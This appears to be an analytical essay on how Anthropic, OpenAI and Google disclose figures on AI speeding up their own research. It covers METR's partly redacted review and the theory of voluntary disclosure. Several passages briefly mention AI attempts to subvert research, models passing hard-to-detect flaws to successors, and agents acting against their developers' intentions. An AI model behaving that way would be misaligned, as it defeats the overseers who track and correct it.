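| April | Anthropic | Staff are about 4 times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview | The staff themselves |
| June | Anthropic | Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added in May | Company code records |
| 6 September | OpenAI | Agents run for 3.1 workdays for every human workday | Usage records |
| 17 September | Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development | Mostly Claude |
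| September | Anthropic | Its models are improving at least 1.5 times as fast as before | Anthropic |
| Between OpenAI's two reports | Google | Agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes | Google |
| 5 November | Anthropic, through the nonprofit METR | Its models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| 18 November | OpenAI | Agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own | OpenAI |

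### Four times as productive

Anthropic published the 4x figure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by an AI safety organisation, objected that outsiders could not tell what the number meant. "Four times as productive" could mean any of these:

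- The company would do as well without AI if everyone worked four times as fast.
- It would do as well without AI if it had four times as many staff.
- Without AI, last week's work would have taken four times as long.
- AI does three quarters of the work.

The third can be true even when the first is far from true. A researcher might ask Claude for ten charts that would have taken days to draw by hand, but that nobody would have drawn without AI. Having them hardly speeds up the company's research.

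Redwood took the first meaning and worked out what it would imply for the pace of AI progress. If staff work four times as fast but have no more computing power for experiments, research effort rises by less than four times. Redwood's formula raises the staff speed-up to the power 0.55, which gives about 2.15. It then assumes that better methods account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, and that faster staff speed up only the methods:

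(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75.

AI progress would then run about 1.75 times as fast as without AI. Redwood is unsure of the power and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the speedup between 1.3 and 2.1 times.

Redwood did not believe the 4x figure. It guessed that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, which by the same formula makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. It also noticed that Anthropic expected a doubling of overall progress to require roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or 40x, while by Redwood's formula about 5.3x would be enough. Redwood could make sense of the gap only if the survey recorded general impressions that didn't correspond to any particular definition.

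Redwood, an outside critic, asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people had spent answering it. Redwood added that if Anthropic thought the survey meant little, it could reasonably leave such figures out of later system cards, which would have ended the series after one figure.

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, reports a March poll of 130 people from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic wrote that it expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower.

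### Anthropic's code and its automation index

Anthropic also reported in the June post that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real gain.

Neither number converts easily into a speed-up. Suppose an engineer used to spend 40 of every 100 hours writing code, and Claude now writes 80% of that code. This saves 32 hours, but checking Claude's code takes 8. The same work now takes 76 hours, so the engineer is only about 1.3 times as fast.

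Other measures in the post depend on Claude's judgement. Claude rated its own success on the most open-ended programming tasks at 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. It also compared a model's proposed next step with a researcher's in 129 research sessions. It preferred the model's in 64% of them, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone off course, so the 64% does not mean that Claude usually has better judgement than its users.

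Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, a test that needs no judge. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This test is the closest thing in the post to a regular series, since the task stays the same for every model. But it covers a narrow part of research in which the goal is already fixed.

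On 17 September Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

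Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3. An index of this kind can jump even when the underlying change is gradual, because much of the work may be just below the threshold for a level and cross it at about the same time.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that AI is evaluating work that AI produced. If newer models rate more generously, the index could rise without any change in the work. Anthropic could check this by having the same model rate both months, or by having people rate a sample.

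Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish these metrics regularly and has suggested that other laboratories do the same. News coverage had shown no second edition by late November. Two months is too short to call that a gap, and "regularly" sets no date after which an edition would be late.

### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR, which tests AI models without payment from their developers, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October at the company's invitation. It measured how fast the models were improving, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

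Anthropic's estimates had been lower than METR's. In late September Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and it later put it at 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models. METR also concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

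A faster rise in scores does not show that AI caused it. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called the estimate very uncertain. It also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam writes that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the leading models. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

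METR also reported that in an October poll, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Staff had put the figure at about 6 for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, and at 4 in March. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because a company does not speed up by the same factor as its individual employees. Redwood had asked in April for a description of the survey much like this one.

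Redwood's formula gives a rough check on the polls. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The formula then implies that staff work 3.8 times as fast, a third of what they reported. The result comes near 12 only if the power is 0.3, where staff speed counts least. The comparison is loose because METR's baseline was a period when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI.

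Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the removals by saying that the details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

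### OpenAI's September report

Before September, OpenAI had published some numbers on its staff's use of agents. Its *How agents are transforming work* reported that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of users at the company were regularly running more than 60 hours of Codex work a day across several agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covered the research organisation in much more detail. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that by mid-August its researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June.

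The 3.1 ratio measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight human hours, including agents that other agents start. That is roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock on working days. Time spent on a failed approach counts as much as time spent on a successful one.

OpenAI warned that research has many bottlenecks and that its overall pace would probably not keep up with such numbers. It also published a less flattering measure of its agents. In the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

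OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay on what businesses can do with AI, soon repeated the 3.1 figure as an example of OpenAI's own experience. A figure that shows customers what they could get from a product benefits its publisher, even if rivals can read it too.

### What changed between September and November

OpenAI wrote in September that it would keep reporting on its progress "even without such a requirement", while protecting security and proprietary information. It did so ten weeks later, on 18 November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The new headline result was that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

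The table compares the measures in the two reports. Some September values appeared only in charts. The entries for code and support requests come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* and Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования*.

| Measure | September | November | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
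| Agent running time | 3.1 workdays per human workday | 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day | Redefined |
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 | Repeated |
| The same for the heaviest tenth of users | Over $7,000 | $23,000 | Repeated |
| Researchers running four or more agents at once | Rising | More than two thirds | Repeated, with a new count of those running 16 or more |
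| Success by length of task | Rising from January to July | Rising from March to October | Repeated by a revised method |
| Successful long tasks in which people stepped in | More than half | The headline rate covers tasks that agents finished on their own | Apparently merged with the success rate |
| Code per contributor | Several times its level before 2025 | Not in the summary | Possibly dropped |
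| Experiments per researcher | Highest since January 2025 | Not in the summary | Possibly dropped |
| Requests to an internal support channel | Down by more than half since January | Not in the summary | Possibly dropped |

The last three rows are based on OpenAI's summary of the update, and those measures may still appear later in the document. OpenAI had already cautioned in September that code and experiment counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, which would be a legitimate reason to give them less space.

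The change in the running-time measure from workdays to calendar days makes growth look slower than it was. Comparing 3.1 with 5.7 directly gives a rise of about 80%. But if researchers work five days in seven, 3.1 per workday is 2.2 per calendar day, and 5.7 is 2.6 times that. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that running time was 11 times its May level, which puts May at about 0.5 per calendar day, or 0.7 per workday. This agrees with OpenAI's September statement that the ratio was below one before June, so the conversion is probably about right.

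The success rates are harder to compare over time. Naam reports that OpenAI updated its method in November, so OpenAI's September chart and the new numbers may not match even for the same month. But OpenAI did recalculate earlier months, since it gave a March figure by the new method. The SEC suggests that companies do this when they change a metric significantly.

A success rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over, as OpenAI acknowledged. In November it put agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If these were the only two kinds of task and agents did not improve at either, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 50% would raise the average success rate from 36% to 52%. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would lower the rate.

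The November update added other kinds of evidence, including a survey of 101 research staff described in the Russian-language news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI asked them how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its computing power. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power.

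The headcount answer implies that a team willing to lose 40% of its people to keep its agents thinks six people with agents are worth ten without, a multiplier of about 1.7. Anthropic's staff gave a multiplier of 12 in the same month. The companies may differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the questions. OpenAI asked people to weigh agents against colleagues, while Anthropic asked how much faster they felt.

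OpenAI also asked where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Staff who worked on the later stages of training and on safety credited all of them to people. Some researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the update, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights, Infobae reports.

OpenAI estimated its overall pace on its internal version of the Epoch index, where frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 1.2 times Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. METR's figure for Anthropic was 1.9 times, but the two comparisons use different starting rates and periods.

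### Google's figures

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%, but described it as code for which engineers had accepted AI suggestions. Both figures cover the whole company, including products such as maps and e-mail, so they are weak evidence about AI research in particular.

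Naam describes a chart that Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini Argon model. Like OpenAI's, it shows how often agents succeed at internal tasks of different lengths, but it covers only one period. From the two companies' data, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised OpenAI's result to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, so the difference doesn't show that its agents are better.

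Naam uses these numbers to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than test-based forecasts suggest. OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks sounds more impressive than 80% on 16-minute ones, though both describe the same agents. Once a developer publishes the whole range, outsiders can choose the number that suits their argument.

### Whether developers avoid a first figure

Fear of setting a precedent evidently does not stop all AI developers from publishing first figures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all done so, and Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers may also have published figures that attracted less notice. OpenAI has updated its figures, and Anthropic has said that it will update its own. Both volunteered to continue, so the fear apparently did not keep them from raising expectations either.

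The record better supports a weaker claim, that developers hold back a figure until it looks impressive. Anthropic launched its index in September at 26%, but the figure would have been below 1% in February. OpenAI published its ratio of agent time to human time about three months after the ratio passed one. Anthropic's June post used data on code per engineer going back to 2021, which the company described as previously unreported. Developers who waited for impressive figures would produce this pattern even if they had no fear of having to publish again. The pattern could also arise innocently, because nobody builds a measure of AI-led research until there is some to measure.

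Rivals may have sped up publication. OpenAI and Anthropic published eleven days apart, too close together for one to have prompted the other's work, though one release may have affected the timing of the other. Google's chart came after OpenAI's and resembled it. Naam now treats OpenAI's data as the standard and calls Anthropic irresponsible for redacting METR's evidence. Dye and Sridhar's theory predicts this kind of pressure on less open firms.

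Most of what developers withhold is the explanation behind the numbers, and McCandlish's reasons for withholding it are proprietary costs. A rival learns little from the fact that Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast, but it could copy the methods behind the speedup if Anthropic disclosed them.

It is not yet clear whether publishing a figure once commits a developer to updating it when the news is bad, because agent use, success rates, staff estimates and the estimated speed-up have all risen with every update. Neither company has named a specific measure and a date for reporting it, so either could replace a number that had started to fall and still keep its promise to go on reporting.

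## How far the reasoning carries over to AI developers

No study has measured what happens to an AI developer that stops publishing a research-acceleration figure, and no developer has clearly stopped yet. The case for expecting a penalty therefore rests on an analogy with retailers, film studios and other companies. The analogy fits some parts of the theory better than others.

### Whether outsiders know that the figure exists

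A developer that has never measured how much AI speeds up its research can truthfully say that it has no figure, but it loses that defence once it publishes one. Anthropic has lost it more thoroughly than most, because outsiders know about some of its internal records. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the records it saw at Anthropic, which include staff surveys for each team, code output, spending on AI agents and the test scores of unreleased models. If Anthropic stopped publishing, few people would believe that it had nothing to publish, whereas outsiders can only guess whether a developer that has never published has any figures.

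A developer might therefore prefer never to measure. In the single-date example, this wouldn't help a company that can measure cheaply if investors can't see which companies measure. Values again run from 0 to 100, and publishing is free. Investors price every silent company at 41, so a company that doesn't measure gets 41. One that measures in secret publishes anything above 41 and hides the rest, which earns it 59 on average. Every company that can measure cheaply will then do so, investors will come to assume it, and the price they put on silent companies will fall towards zero.

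Ignorance protects a company only if outsiders can see that it is genuine. Even then, the company gains nothing if publishing is free, because investors price it at 50, the same as the average when all companies publish. It does gain if publishing has a cost. In Verrecchia's model with a cost of 10, companies that know their figures end up with 42 on average, so a company that could prove its ignorance would be 8 points better off. A developer that worries about rivals therefore has some reason not to measure.

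AI developers would find it hard to prove that they lack the data, and it would hurt them to go without it. They already hold the raw material. Anthropic, for example, built its automation index from records such as Slack messages. Developers also need to know whether their tools work. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for automated research, which the company can't act on without measuring whether its models have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models already had.

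But an AI developer is more likely than a company that tracks customer renewals to stop having a figure for honest reasons. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for developers and governments to track, and describes how some of them stop being useful. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reached the top of the scale on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Surveys can miss a gain once researchers no longer think of an automated task as part of their job. In the two-year example, investors value a company that goes silent after a disclosure at 24 if a company that has a figure keeps it with probability 0.9, but at 35 if the probability is 0.7. If developers are closer to 0.7, which is only a guess, disclosing a first figure puts less pressure on them to continue than it would put on a retailer.

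### Whether anyone can check it

The unraveling argument assumes that published figures are true, but nobody audits research-acceleration figures. Anthropic's August risk report shows how much latitude this gives a developer in describing its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) relays METR's comparison of the public version with a private one. Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

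Readers can work out what a vague statement means only if they know what impression the speaker wants to give. With that knowledge, Grossman's buyers, who read "at least six" apples as exactly six, could have interpreted Anthropic's "not yet 2". A reader who thought that Anthropic wanted to look slow would take it to mean barely under 2, which was close to the private estimate. A reader who thought that it wanted to look fast would reason that a company near 2 would have said so, and might guess 1.3.

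Outsiders can estimate some measures. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the number of researchers, which is partly visible on LinkedIn, and how developers divide their computing power. Outsiders cannot see models that a developer keeps to itself. The Indian Express reports that METR's analysis covered three such models whose training finished between July and October.

METR's visit served partly as an audit. Under the terms set out in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could not publish what Anthropic removed, but it could disclose that material was missing and whether the findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence exists, who has seen it and that it mattered, but not which conclusion it supports, since METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages.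 In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, METR told the public that they must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

Naam explains that his article makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company had not released data as detailed or as good as OpenAI's, or as what Google was starting to offer. Anthropic had published more headline numbers than Google, whose chart covers a single period. Naam values OpenAI's monthly success rates for tasks of different lengths because he can do his own calculations with them. He can do much less with the statement that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research.

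Dye and Sridhar's theory predicts that silent firms suffer when rivals publish, but Naam criticises Anthropic, which had published, by name and mentions the developers that have published least only as "other AI companies". A thin disclosure may draw more criticism than none, because critics can see what to ask for. Naam is only one commentator, and he relies on OpenAI's data. Mowshowitz also wanted fewer redactions, but he praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation.

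### Which direction is bad news

The disclosure models assume that a higher figure is better news for everyone who reads it. A high research-acceleration figure divides its readers.

The document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public gives investors a reason to like AI that improves AI, and regulators a reason to be alarmed by it. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also warned that models could pass on hard-to-detect flaws to their successors, and that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate them.

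A low figure can also be awkward. Chan and colleagues consider experiments that compare AI working alone with people working alongside AI. If the mixed teams do much better, the result undermines companies' marketing claims about their agents. If AI does better alone, the public may worry about unemployment or runaway progress.

This division can stop unraveling by itself. Suppose every developer has a figure between 0 and 100, publishing is free and outsiders know both facts. A share f of developers care most about investors and want to look fast. The others care most about regulators and want to look slow. Outsiders can't tell which kind any developer is. A developer that wants to look fast publishes if its figure is above S, the value outsiders assume for a silent one, and a developer that wants to look slow publishes if its figure is below S. Setting S equal to the average figure of the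 silent developers gives

S = 100·√(1 − f) / (√f + √(1 − f)).

| Developers that want to look fast (f) | Assumed figure of a silent developer (S) | Developers that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Almost none |
| 90% | 25 | 30% |
| 80% | 33 | 40% |
| 50% | 50 | 50% |

If only one developer in ten wants to look slow, 30% of developers stay silent. If half want to look slow and half want to look fast, outsiders learn nothing from silence, because as many silent developers are hiding high figures as low ones. The implicit commitment would then disappear, since a developer that ended its series would look average.

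A developer's preference may also change as its figure rises. A small speed-up is a selling point that alarms few people, but a large one can cross the company's own safety threshold, so a developer near that threshold has a motive to understate its speed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic's wording in August is consistent with such a motive, though honest uncertainty would also explain it.

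### Who can punish silence

A listed company's share price can fall within hours if investors are displeased. Anthropic published all its own figures before its shares began trading on 19 November, so it had no share price at the time. Investors in an unlisted company can usually ask for numbers in confidence, so they have little need to draw conclusions when the company doesn't publish them.

Other audiences have slower ways to respond. Staff already know much of what the company withholds, and Chan and colleagues expect developers to publish good survey results partly to attract recruits. Journalists and commentators can criticise, and legislators can demand documents. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and much else, a suggestion he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A document is easier to demand when one knows it exists, so a developer that has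 disclosed something is more exposed to such demands than one that has disclosed nothing.

Now that Anthropic is listed, its public shareholders can sell if managers stop publishing a measure, but they cannot remove those managers. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The co-founders may have to wait up to a year before selling their own shares, which should make them care about the price a year from now. In Einhorn and Ziv's model, managers who care more about later prices are more reluctant to start a series. If that applies here, Anthropic should now be slower to introduce new measures than it was while private.

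SpaceX, which also develops AI models, listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google's parent company and Meta have been listed for years. AI research is only one of these companies' activities, so a missing figure would probably move their shares very little. Researchers who want to measure the share-price penalty for a missing figure will have a better chance with Anthropic.

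### The case for not starting

Developers can offer four main reasons for not publishing a first figure: precedent, rivals, misreading and regulators.

The fear of setting a precedent is reasonable, partly because outsiders can turn one disclosure into a series. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and in November it reviewed the same section of the August report. Anthropic could now hardly drop that section without comment. But a developer can limit its commitment by announcing, with the first figure, that it will publish the measure for one year. Because it would decide this before knowing the later numbers, stopping on schedule would not suggest bad news. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead made open-ended promises to keep reporting, so when a particular measure disappears, readers have to guess why.

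The objection about rivals is partly commercial and partly about safety. McCandlish argues that giving other developers a roadmap would also increase the risks that METR worries about. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters to Anthropic, because both would lead to the same redactions. Chan and colleagues' ratings suggest that the objection is much stronger for some measures than for others.

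| Measure | Sensitivity | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | Low | Strong performers will publish them anyway; weak results may go missing |
| Staff views on their own productivity | Low | Subjective, and of little use to competitors |
| Computing power needed to reach a given score | Low to moderate | Leaders may advertise it; laggards may not want to show where they stand |
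| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high | Could damage confidence in products and reveal weaknesses |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | High | Reveals how the company decides and what its strategy is |

Most of the figures that developers published in 2026 resemble the first two rows. But even a speed-up figure alone is of some use to a rival. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which helps competitors rule out one explanation.

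Readers could well misread the figures when staff report being 12 times as productive but test scores rise 1.9 times as fast. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that new data might not settle disagreement over how far automation will go, because people interpret it through different assumptions about how AI research works. Their paper summarises a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities.

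However, silence does not prevent misreading, because outsiders then rely on forecasts. Naam calculates that estimates based on test scores put the length of task agents can handle at 33 times the figure in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the figure in Google's. A developer that wants to look fast may be content with such forecasts. OpenAI's published data made its agents look much weaker than the forecasts did.

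Developers may also fear regulators and politicians. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic warned investors its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing. A company in that position might hesitate to publish a number that sounds like another warning.

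OpenAI used its figures to ask for regulation. Three days after the company's September report, its head of global affairs cited OpenAI's research as evidence of where AI is heading and called for mandatory national safety rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A developer that expects regulation may prefer that officials base it on the developer's own numbers.

### What a reporting duty or a common timetable would change

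Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Developers have released much more since then, but still by choice, so the published figures may be unusually good. In the single-date example, the firms that publish are worth 71 on average, while the average across all firms is 50. A reader who took the published figures as typical would overestimate the average firm's value by 21.

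If every developer had to publish, this bias would disappear, and outsiders would take a missing figure as a breach of the rules. Developers would also worry less about setting a precedent, because outsiders would expect further figures because of the law rather than past disclosures.

The effect of a disclosure requirement would depend largely on how precisely lawmakers defined the figure. When Britain introduced quarterly statements and accepted ones without figures, many companies that had voluntarily published sales and earnings figures stopped doing so. Requiring AI developers to "report on" research automation could have the same effect.

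Lehane wants "shared measures for tracking progress toward recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that develops its own successors. He would apply the rules only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems and would require independent assessment. He does not name the measures or say whether the public would see them. OpenAI already publishes more detail than its rivals, so measures modelled on its own reports would presumably be less of a burden for OpenAI than for them.

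Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. They suggest it for AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how computing power is divided among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Confidential reports would largely solve the problem of divided audiences, because a regulator could see a high figure without rivals or investors seeing it, but the public would learn little about any one company.

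An industry average can reveal information about individual companies when few of them contribute to it. If three developers report speed-ups that average 1.6, a developer whose own figure is 1.9 can work out that the other two average 1.45. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's figure.

A common timetable would help even without a legal duty, because developers could no longer choose to report when their figures looked good. On a fixed date in February, for example, Anthropic would have had to report an automation index of less than 1%. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that a shared date is workable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for an assessment covering the same four weeks. The assessment dealt with the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' intentions, not with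 research speed. Taking part was voluntary, but a developer that dropped out of a later round would probably attract more notice than one that let its own series lapse.

### What the law requires, and what a listing adds

Toner and colleagues found that the first transparency laws for advanced AI did not focus on research automation. Lehane lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as state legislation that OpenAI has supported. In September he asked for shared measures, which suggests that none of the three had provided any, so publishing a research-acceleration figure still appears to be voluntary.

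In the same month, OpenAI endorsed two California bills about the people who might check such a figure. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. As Lehane describes them, neither would require a developer to publish how fast its research is going.

A stock-market listing brings disclosure duties that are not specific to AI. The SEC's 2020 guidance on company metrics would apply to the automation index if Anthropic included it in its regular reports. Even if Anthropic left the index out, the older duty to disclose the key variables that managers use could still apply. If Mowshowitz is right about the business plan, SEC staff could ask whether a measure of research speed is one of those variables, much as they asked News Corp about its subscriber numbers. Anthropic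 could reply that it runs the business by revenue and computing costs, and that its estimates of research speed are too uncertain to matter to a reasonable investor.

Anthropic must now also follow Regulation Fair Disclosure, so it can't reassure selected analysts by privately giving them a material figure that it withholds from everyone else. It also has to weigh the risk of lawsuits, because if its share price fell after a disclosure like the one in August, shareholders could compare the public wording with the private estimate. Many executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues limited voluntary disclosure for fear of lawsuits, and Anthropic's lawyers may want it to publish fewer figures than it did as a private company.
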